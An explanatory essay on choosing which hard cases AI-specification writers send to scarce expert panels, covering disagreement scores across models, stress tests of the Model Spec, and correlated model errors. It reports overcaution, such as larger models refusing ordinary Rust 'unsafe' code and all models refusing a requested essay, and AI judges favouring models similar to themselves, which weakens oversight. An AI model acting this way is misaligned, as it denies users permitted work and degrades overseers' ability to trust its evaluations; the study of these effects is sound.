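# Choosing which hard cases merit scarce expert adjudication

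## How cases refine AI principles, and why expert judgment is scarce

Companies that build AI models now write specifications, or constitutions, that set out how the models should behave. These documents contain principles, ranging from a narrow ban on helping to build a weapon to a broad commitment to honesty, and developers use them to train models and grade their answers. No set of principles settles every situation in advance, so developers and researchers test the principles on hard cases, which are concrete situations where the principles conflict, give no guidance, or have more than one reasonable reading. They ask people for a verdict on each case, meaning a judgment on how the AI should behave in it. Models can write hundreds of thousands of hard cases, but a panel of experts that studies and discusses each one can judge only dozens, or at best hundreds, so someone has to choose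 which cases the experts see.

### Two published documents

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the latest version dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of that version, argued that models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI arranged the text around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these values, but they often conflict, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026),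 and a document of this kind is necessarily about trade-offs.

OpenAI ranks instructions to resolve conflicts between them. Its October 2025 text sets out five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which nobody can override; system rules, which only OpenAI can set; instructions from developers who build products on the model; instructions from users; and guidelines, which even a hint in the conversation can override. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The ranking determines whose instruction takes precedence, but it helps less when the person with the most at stake is a third party who has given no instructions.

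Anthropic introduced its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 with a post, *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In *Claude’s Constitution*, the company describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution applies to the general-access Claude models, and some specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the Model Spec's primary audience. Mowshowitz also sees a difference in substance, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. The same expert verdict on a hard case might therefore lead to different revisions, perhaps a sharper rule or a new example in the Model Spec and a fuller account of the reasons in the constitution.

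A published principle affects a model only when someone applies it in training or in use. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) mentions that developers can use principles to produce training examples or put them in a system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a conversation starts. In Anthropic's early version of the training route, proposed by Yuntao Bai and colleagues in 2022, a model compared pairs of answers against the written principles, and further training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers can then measure how well a model follows the principles. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of test scenarios that measures how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. The suite is meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples.

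Both companies concede that their models fall short of the text. OpenAI says that training lags behind revisions to the Spec, sometimes teaches behavior that contradicts it, and can never cover the long tail of real situations. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. A bad answer may therefore come from a flaw in the text or from poor training on a sound text. To tell which, one has to compare the expert verdict with what the text implies, rather than with the model's answer.

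### The refinement loop

Refining AI principles takes four steps. First, someone collects cases or has a model generate them. Second, people give a verdict on each case. Third, the writers of the principles work out what the current wording implies for each case and compare that with the verdict. Fourth, they change the wording where it disagrees with the verdict or gives no answer. The next batch of cases tests the change.

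OpenAI says its staff revise the Model Spec when the public reports edge cases or confusion, and when testing turns up ambiguities that reasonable readers could interpret differently, leading to different behavior. New products and changes in company policy also force revisions, presumably sometimes without any troublesome case behind them. OpenAI compares this arrangement to a written constitution and its case law, because a constitution cannot anticipate every case and a working system also needs explicit rulings.

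*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early description of the first half of the loop. The team, mostly from the University of Washington, used legal advice as its example and started with 33 seed cases, many of them questions posted to a Reddit legal advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of players across the United States sells user data, runs advertisements, and asks what the company's legal strategy should consider.

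The team then brought in 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers from the United States and Britain, for six online workshops in August 2023, in groups of three or four. The experts saw the seed cases with five kinds of response an AI might give: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that refers the person to a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which responses they would be content for the public to receive and which features of the case, which Feng and colleagues call key dimensions, led to that choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play, what kind of data it gathers, what its advertisers collect, and how the terms of service are worded.

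GPT-4, an OpenAI model, next rewrote seed cases along one dimension at a time. It turned the question about advertisers into three new cases: one where the advertisers play no part in collecting data, one where they collect it and keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the company. Crowd raters (members of the public or paid annotators giving many quick judgments) scored each of the five responses from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, likely harm to themselves, and likely harm to others who ask the same question. They could also edit a generated case to remove nonsense.

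Feng and colleagues sensibly used the scarce expert hours to find out what makes cases differ, and had the public rate the many variations. But they assigned cases to raters at random, and they were still looking for a measure that would show when they had collected enough judgments. Random assignment is reasonable when there are enough raters to cover the whole pool. If the judges are a handful of experts, they would spend most of their time on cases from which little can be learned. The team also intended its repository to complement written principles, so its process mostly leaves out the later steps of the loop, comparison and revision.

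### The teenager's messages

An invented case shows what the writers of principles are up against.

A father writes to a general-purpose assistant about his fourteen-year-old daughter. For about a month she has eaten little, skipped football practice and kept her door shut, and when he asks, she says she is fine. Last night he unlocked her phone with a passcode she does not know he has and copied three weeks of messages between her and a friend he has never met. Much of it is slang he cannot follow. Without her knowledge, he pastes the messages into the conversation and asks the assistant to explain them, identify the friend and tell him whether to worry. Nothing in the messages plainly points to danger.

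The assistant could do everything he wants. It could look only for signs of danger and report those, or decline to interpret the messages and help him prepare for a conversation with her. It could also start by asking what he is afraid of.

OpenAI's five values do not decide between these. The father is the user, and faithfulness to his intent favors reading the messages. Harm is possible either way, since he may miss a real danger or may wreck his daughter's trust over nothing. Human agency could mean his or hers. Care, in Newsroom America's summary, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social norms, but families differ a good deal on this norm. OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports as unchanged, include a commitment to safeguard individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". This could protect only the person talking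 to the model, or also the person whose words someone else has pasted in. The Under-18 Principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 address conversations with teenagers, and the daughter is not in this conversation.

Small changes in the facts could change the verdict. The daughter might be nine or seventeen, and she might have agreed to occasional checks. The messages might mention pills, or the man might be a parent without custody. These are dimensions in Feng and colleagues' sense, and varying any of them produces more cases.

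### What a verdict is for

A verdict on the father's request can serve three purposes, and a case that suits one of them may suit another badly.

The most obvious reason to send a case to experts is to settle that case, since the assistant has to respond to requests like his. For this purpose, the verdict doesn't need to generalize, and the best cases to send are those that come up often or can lead to serious harm, with all their messy details included.

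A verdict can also set a precedent for similar cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws on the law, where a precedent can serve both as a rule for later cases and as an example of how a rule applies to facts, and where judges give reasons to guide later decision-makers. Chen and Zhang tested whether precedents help when the decision-makers are laypeople or language models. Their method retrieves past cases worded like the new one, asks the decision-maker to mark which ones apply, and derives the decision from those. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated posts for toxicity. In four of the five groups, precedents produced decisions significantly closer to the group's own standard than written guidelines did. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when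 people decided and 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. It was statistically significant only when the chosen precedents bound the final decision.

This is good evidence that stored verdicts can carry over to new cases, at least where the answer is "keep", "remove" or a number on a scale. It is less certain that a reasoned verdict on the father's request would carry over as well. If the aim is to set a precedent, the best case is a typical one that depends on a single conflict and on which judges can take a firm position. Feng and colleagues warn that generated cases often fail this test, either because people don't care much about the outcome or because a key detail is missing. OpenAI likewise tries to keep extraneous ambiguity out of the examples in its Model Spec.

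The remaining purpose is to expose a fault in the text. Caputo describes how the meaning of a legal rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to diverse cases and confront its ambiguities one by one. A case that makes a poor precedent may still serve this purpose well. If two careful readers of the privacy commitment disagree about whether it protects the daughter, the writers learn that the wording is loose, whatever the panel decides about the father. A rare or contrived case can also expose a fault, but an easy case can do so only if the text implies an answer that nearly everyone rejects. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI's stated policy is to use a small number of informative examples, often close to a decision boundary.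 If he is right, OpenAI did not follow that policy when it selected the examples.

### The bottleneck

A model can write a case in seconds, and varying a small set of cases quickly produces many more. Suppose that each of the 33 legal seed cases had five dimensions with three settings each. Changing one dimension at a time would give 495 variations. Combining the settings freely would give 243 versions of each seed, or 8,019 cases. One stress test of published specifications, discussed in the next section, generated about 410,000 scenarios.

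Deliberation does not speed up in the same way. In the legal workshops, each expert presented the considerations that mattered to them and then heard comments from the others, so every additional expert added time. If a panel of four could study, discuss and decide a case in half an hour, which is a generous assumption, it would decide 48 cases over three full days. Working on nothing else for a 2,000-hour year, the panel would decide 4,000 cases, about one percent of 410,000, so the whole set would take roughly a century. The experts would also have to be paid. Several panels working in parallel would finish sooner, but the supply of people with the right combination of expertise, for example in both adolescent psychology and family law, is limited, and separate panels may decide differently.

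OpenAI has dropped some guidance, such as advice to show work on calculations, because newer models learn the behavior without it. On conflicts of value, however, the company argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-off to make, and that a rule such as "be helpful and safe" would leave all such decisions to the model. If that is correct, better models will relieve experts of the easy questions and leave them with cases like the father's. The document can also absorb only so many verdicts. OpenAI keeps the examples few, has a broad group of internal reviewers examine revisions, and wants the document to be able to change without becoming unstable. Thousands of verdicts would overwhelm that process even if someone paid for them.

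Most of the candidate pool, the full set of cases that could be selected, will never reach an expert. Triage, the sorting of that pool by how much each case deserves expert judgment, starts with a score, an easily obtained signal that a case is hard. A high score alone doesn't justify convening a panel, so the next step is to estimate the value of the verdict, meaning how much it would improve later decisions. That value then needs to be weighted by how often such cases arise and how much damage a wrong answer does. It makes sense to allocate the budget among AI screening, crowd raters and experts only after these steps. The resulting docket, the list of chosen cases, differs from the pool by design, so somebody has to check what the selection has distorted before drawing general conclusions from the verdicts. Because every step involves discretion, somebody must also settle who makes these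 choices, and whether the company that wrote the principles should choose the cases that test them.

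## Using disagreement among models to find hard cases

A simple way to score a candidate pool is to give each case to several models and measure how much their answers differ. The idea goes back to *Query by Committee* (1992), in which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky looked for a way to teach a program a rule with as few labeled examples as possible. They trained several copies of the program, the committee, on the same labeled examples. They then looked for an input that split the committee evenly between two classifications, asked a teacher for the right label, and retrained the committee with that label added.

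For example, suppose the rule is a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the teacher says only whether a proposed number is too high or too low. The answers so far confine the hidden number to an interval, and each committee member is a random guess from that interval. A proposed number that splits a large committee evenly lies near the middle of the interval, so the answer cuts it roughly in half, and ten such proposals shrink it to about a thousandth of its original length. Random proposals shrink it much more slowly, because as the interval narrows, more of them fall outside it, where the answer is already certain.

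Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyzed a two-member version of this algorithm. It takes examples one at a time from a random stream, picks two rules at random from all those that fit the labels so far, and requests a label only if their predictions differ. They proved that errors fall exponentially with the number of labels for a useful class of problems. They also found that gaining the most information doesn't always reduce errors. If the rule consists of two hidden numbers, a learner can gain the maximum information every time by asking only about the first, and still make errors about the second. Drawing examples from the stream that the learner will later face avoids this. Ranking a docket only by how informative each case looks could likewise use every verdict on one kind of conflict.

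These proofs assume that one correct rule exists, that the learners can represent it exactly, and that the teacher never errs. The committee members differ only because their shared examples fit more than one rule. None of this holds for hard cases. Experts may disagree about the right verdict, and language models differ in their training data, their size and the company that built them. The proofs therefore don't establish that disagreement among language models points to hard cases, so this has to be tested.

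### The disagreement score

The most thorough attempt so far is the large stress test mentioned in the previous section, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The team started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write user requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values. These requests were rather neutral, so the models also wrote two variants of each in which the user already leans toward one of the values. In one request, a user has a board meeting in thirty minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. After the team removed refusals and incomplete texts,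 over 410,000 scenarios remained.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Asking a model to rate an answer directly often gives unreliable numbers, so the team scored answers in two steps. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it. A model then matched each of the twelve answers to a point on that scale. This gives twelve scores for each of the two values, and the disagreement score, D, is the larger of the two standard deviations:

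D = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

Suppose five models answer the father who pasted in his daughter's messages, and one of the two values being scored is respect for privacy. One model explains every message (0), another explains most of them (1), a third reports only signs of danger (3), a fourth declines but helps him prepare a conversation (5), and the last refuses to look at the messages (6). The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 9, 4, 0, 4 and 9, which average 5.2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5.2, or about 2.28. Zhang and colleagues flag a scenario when D is at least 1.5, so they would flag this one whatever the scores on the other value. If the models had scored 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the mean would be 3.2, the average squared distance 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.4. The scenario would then be flagged only if the models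 split on the other value.

A score of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart, but the gap needed to reach 1.5 depends on the number of models. With two models, three points is enough. A lone dissenter among five otherwise unanimous models has to be four points away, and one among twelve has to be at the opposite end of the scale from the rest. *Too long; didn't solve*, a 2026 paper on why models fail at certain problems, warns that the possible variance across models depends on their mean. On a scale from 0 to 6, a case with an average above about 5.6 or below about 0.4 can never reach the threshold. D is therefore better at finding broad splits than lone objections, and Zhang and colleagues searched for outliers separately, looking for answers at least four points away from those of nine or more other models.

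Many of the generated scenarios resemble each other, and reviewing forty versions of one dilemma would waste the panel's time. The team converted each scenario into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar scenarios lie close together, and then selected ones that lie far apart. They weighted the distances by D, which favors the more divisive of two similar scenarios. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models.

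### What the score predicted

To test whether a high D goes with faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the OpenAI models' answers against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three evaluator models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole spec, a scenario and one answer, and rated the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if a majority of the evaluators rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

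| Source of 1,000 sampled scenarios | At least one of the five models fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Selecting for disagreement partly explains the figures for at least one failure, because when answers run from one end of a scale to the other, one of them is likely to break a rule. The cases where all five models fail are more informative, since a wide spread of answers should make it easier for at least one to comply, if the text allows compliance at all. The team also sampled scenarios from different ranges of disagreement among the OpenAI models, and the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest range to 9.7% in the highest.

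At these rates, a reviewer would read about 91 random scenarios to find one in which every model fails, but only about 20 if the scenarios were chosen for high disagreement among OpenAI models, and about 10 if they came from the highest range of disagreement.

Still, in 949 of the 1,000 scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI models, at least one model passed. The result also depends heavily on the rule for failing an answer. If one evaluator's objection is enough, the share of scenarios in the highest range where all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The evaluators often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

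One of their disputes concerned an answer that gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. o3 judged that the answer complied because everything in the curriculum was correct, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission itself breached factual accuracy. A panel of science teachers might have split the same way or found the question easy, but no panel saw it. Only AI judges decided what counted as a failure, and one of them, o3, was also among the five models being tested. The 5.1% is therefore how often AI judges find fault with every answer, and the rate for experts could be higher or lower.

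A provocative request may also make models disagree and make each model's answer worse, even if the specification is clear about what to do. In their summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining data and alignment procedures also produce differences between models, and that they cannot call gaps in the specification the sole cause. They add that they took their values from Claude conversations and relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement, and they name human feedback on the scenarios as future work.

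### Disagreement and compliance together

The two measures are more useful together. When disagreement is high and every answer fails, the most likely explanation is that the text contradicts itself or leaves a term open to interpretation. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Helping may break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". In another scenario, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer appealed to social equity and another's to the market, and the evaluators found that both violated the requirement of an objective point of view. It is hard to say what an objective answer would have been, but a panel's reasons might show whether the requirement needs an exception or a better definition.

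Models can also disagree strongly when every answer passes. In one case, a user who felt in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some also suggested lawful ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The evaluators rated all the answers compliant, although a person in danger would find some of them much more useful. A verdict would establish whether the writers should require the extra help or leave it to the model.

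The score misses cases where the models agree and all fail. Every OpenAI model declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the evaluators judged that this broke a commitment to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Model Spec tells models to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. An expert in public health might well defend the refusal and fault the spec's text, but the disagreement score doesn't flag the case for expert review. A compliance check or a direct search can find such cases. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of request that lead a model to violate its specification, a method that doesn't depend on disagreement between models.

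If the answers agree and all pass, a panel has little to add. Suppose a user asks for honest comments on a friend's poem, and all five models offer a fair criticism with some encouragement. Honesty and kindness conflict slightly here, but the text and the models handle this well enough.

### Other reasons for a split

Some independent work supports treating disagreement among models as a sign that a case is ambiguous. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 400 customer-service scenarios around unclear phrases in Amazon's returns policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused". Four models applying the policy often reached different outcomes, and each model agreed with itself more than with the others. Two people also assessed ten of the tasks and disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Every task was written to be ambiguous, so the results are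 better evidence that ambiguity leads to disagreement than that disagreement implies ambiguity.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) compares how three models chose statistical methods for published research. The models made the same choice on a paper where one option was clearly invalid, but disagreed on three papers where several methods were defensible. This pattern is encouraging, but the researchers selected those three papers because the first two models had already disagreed about them.

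Another cause of disagreement, and the most obvious, is company policy. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026) compares ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to the same prompts. The answers were mostly similar, but ChatGPT was willing to roast a balding computer science professor, as the Model Spec stipulates. Neither company needs an expert panel to resolve that difference. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to stress ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Part of the disagreement among the twelve models therefore reflects stable differences between companies, which would appear even if every specification were clear.

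Safety filters can also cause disagreement. Claude 4 Opus ran with a separate classifier for biological risks, which blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Claude 4 Sonnet often answered where Opus refused, which raised the disagreement score without revealing anything about the constitution. Training can have a similar effect. Several larger models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller ones recognized the request as harmless.

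Weak models add noise. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) cautions that a committee whose members answer almost at random selects no better than random sampling, and possibly worse. A model that misreads a long request can change D as much as one that understands it and reaches a principled judgment. Adding cheap models to a committee can therefore make selection worse, so it makes sense to first drop any model that fails on easy cases with known answers.

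The way models are questioned can also distort measured disagreement. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, first without and then with the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When the models compared values in the abstract, they used the added options in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like conflict. The opposite error is possible in the stress test, where models answered freely. An answer that weighs both sides presumably scores near 3 on both values, so twelve hesitant answers could produce a D close to zero.

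### Checking a flagged case

Three checks separate most of these causes, and none requires an expert. The first is to calculate D only for models trained on the same specification. If models from different companies disagree but models from the same company agree, the cause is probably a difference in policy. The stress test is consistent with this. All five OpenAI models failed in 5.1% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models and in 3.6% of those that divided all twelve models, although with 1,000 scenarios in each sample the gap could be partly chance. The check is imperfect because two models from one company can differ in size, filters, and the version of the specification used in training. A reviewer should at least read the refusals, since a filter often produces a short, uniform refusal that ignores the details of the request.

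The second check is to resample, giving each model the identical request many times. If, in ten attempts at the father's request, one model always scores 1 or 2 on privacy and another always scores 5, their difference is stable. If the first model's scores range from 0 to 6, the original gap between the two may have been due to chance. The case can still be useful, because a capable model whose answers vary this much may have received conflicting signals in training, but that is a different finding from a stable difference between models.

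The third check is to rephrase the case while keeping the facts that matter. One version might replace the father with a mother, another might put the request before the background, and a third might leave out how worried the parent is. If the models still disagree on every version, the disagreement is probably about the conflict between privacy and parental care. If they disagree only when the parent sounds desperate, they may be reacting to pressure from the user. The variants in the stress test allow a rough version of this check, since each conflict appears once in neutral form and twice with a user who has already taken a side.

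Combining the checks multiplies the number of responses. Five models, ten attempts and four phrasings make 200 responses per case, or more than five million for all 26,295 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed. A shortlist of 1,000 would require 200,000, about two-thirds more than the roughly 120,000 responses the same five models gave when each answered 24,000 scenarios once. It therefore makes sense to score the whole pool quickly and run the careful checks only on cases that score near the top.

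Even a disagreement that passes all three checks is only a reason to look closer. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models on particular software applications, treats a disagreement as a candidate for verification and notes that two different outputs may both be valid. It also calls agreement weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and can share mistakes. One can check whether the text itself is ambiguous by asking several models what it requires and measuring how much their readings vary, as a later section explains.

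### Whether models hesitate where people divide

Disagreement among models may reveal faults in a text. It might also predict where people will disagree, in which case AI screening could find the cases on which a panel is likely to split.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging evidence from the law. Three law-trained annotators studied 110 United States Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent, and answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in each of the 220 opinions. One question is whether the opinion treats law as inseparable from morality. For each question, the annotators chose one of two opposing views or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Each annotator needed more than an hour per case, so the team could not cover the other 379 cases in its collection.

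Ten recent models then answered the same questions. All ten chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three annotators had answered differently. The models agreed most with the annotators on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other.

Part of this pattern results from the design. With three options, annotators can all give different answers only if one of them chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", so the models may have found passages that a person also considered unclear. The task was also to recognize a view in an opinion, which is easier to check than a judgment about what somebody ought to do. Hesitation doesn't explain every mismatch, because for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common kind was a firm answer that contradicted an annotator's.

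The evidence is less favorable on everyday moral questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 user judgments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite each post to make it harder to recognize. Then they asked the tested models for as many judgments as people had given on each dilemma, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with people's. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. As opinion approached an even split, the average gap grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models. With a gap of that size, a model's answers would split 84 to 16 on a dilemma that split people 50 to 50. Many models kept giving the same judgment, usually "acceptable", on dilemmas that divided the forum.

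Pooling models helped a little. A council that drew its answers from all the tested models had the smallest average gap from people, 0.22 compared with 0.25 for the best single models, but its gap was still about 0.3 on the most divisive dilemmas. These models are older than those in the legal study, and newer ones might do better.

The two studies also allowed different answers. Models in the legal study could label a question as hard, while those in the Reddit study had to label the behavior acceptable or unacceptable. Mahajan and colleagues showed that a forced choice hides uncertainty, which may account for some of the contrast. The father's request is closer to the Reddit dilemmas than to the reading of a judicial opinion, so a low disagreement score would be poor evidence that parents, teenagers and psychologists agree about it. Giving models a "hard to say" option and recording how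 often they use it would add a second signal with little extra work, but nobody has yet shown that this signal predicts how an expert panel would divide on such a case.

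## Cases on which models agree and may still be wrong

A filter based on disagreement discards cases on which the models give the same answer, on the assumption that a shared answer is probably right. That assumption is safer when the models make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three judges each give a wrong answer in 10% of cases. All three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but once in 10 if their errors fully coincide. Now suppose the errors only partly overlap: 5% of cases mislead every judge, and each judge errs independently on enough of the others to bring its total to 10%. All three are then wrong together in about one case in 20. Adding more judges barely lowers that rate, because the same 5% of cases would mislead them too. If the errors were fully independent, five judges would all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases.

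The same cases can easily mislead different language models, because developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, and sometimes build one model on top of another.

### How often wrong answers coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the model-hosting company HuggingFace, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average pair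 matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because test writers include wrong options that look right, and people who don't know the answer also tend to pick those. Some of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions.

On HuggingFace, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than two mediocre models from one company. Models can also be closely alike without their names showing it. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer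 on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Simply counting how often two models agree would not reveal this, because two accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that corrects for accuracy:

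CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the same figure for two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 81% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so expected agreement is about 0.813. If the two actually agree on 87% of questions, CAPA is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.30. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

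Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model that had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that had scored 51%. The team also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, agreement among a committee of models will become less informative as the models improve.

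*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found even closer overlap among recent models. It compared two kinds of AI grader on essays, chatbot replies and other texts with human ratings. Decision models return only a probability for each permitted verdict, while ordinary language models reason in words first. The researchers expected the two designs to err on different cases, but when a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, three language models repeated its error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50.3% if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated the errors.

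In that test, "wrong" means different from the human rating. Rao and Callison-Burch note that Jev and the language models were stricter than the human raters on six of the seven sets of texts graded on a scale, which could reflect an unwritten rating convention. Part of the overlap may therefore come from a difference in standards.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict 568 events. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which suggests a shared fault. The average correlation of 0.77 between their errors is weaker evidence. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so all three errors contain the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters who gave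 unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Most of these results concern questions with a known answer. The grading study comes closer to judgment, as does another part of the work by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. Shared text and similar training could also produce shared moral errors, so some are reasonable to expect, but the percentages don't apply to moral questions. CAPA can't be calculated without an answer key, which hard cases lack. For moral questions, researchers can compare the models with people instead.

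*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judgments on 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did seven models. For three of the five types of scenario, the annotators and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of scenarios, but their reasons matched much less well. In one scenario, a person is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies that they don't need to because they stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

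The difference matters when the facts change. If the driver says the car is borrowed, the annotators' reason for rejecting the excuse still applies, but the models' reason does not. Writers who want a precedent might therefore send a case to a panel even when everyone agrees on the answer, because the reasons determine which later cases the precedent covers.

The gap between people and models is smaller than the title suggests, however. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. On everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.35 between an annotator and a model, only slightly below the 0.42 between two annotators. Among the three leading models it was much higher, at 0.69. The team acknowledges that a model's stated reason may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

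On some scenarios the models also agreed on a verdict that the people rejected. In one, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, while the three leading models and two Gemma models from Google did not. A committee of those five models would have a disagreement score near zero, so a filter based on that score could discard the case even though the annotators disagreed with the models. The models aren't necessarily wrong, since the annotators shared a broadly Central European background and people elsewhere might side with the models.

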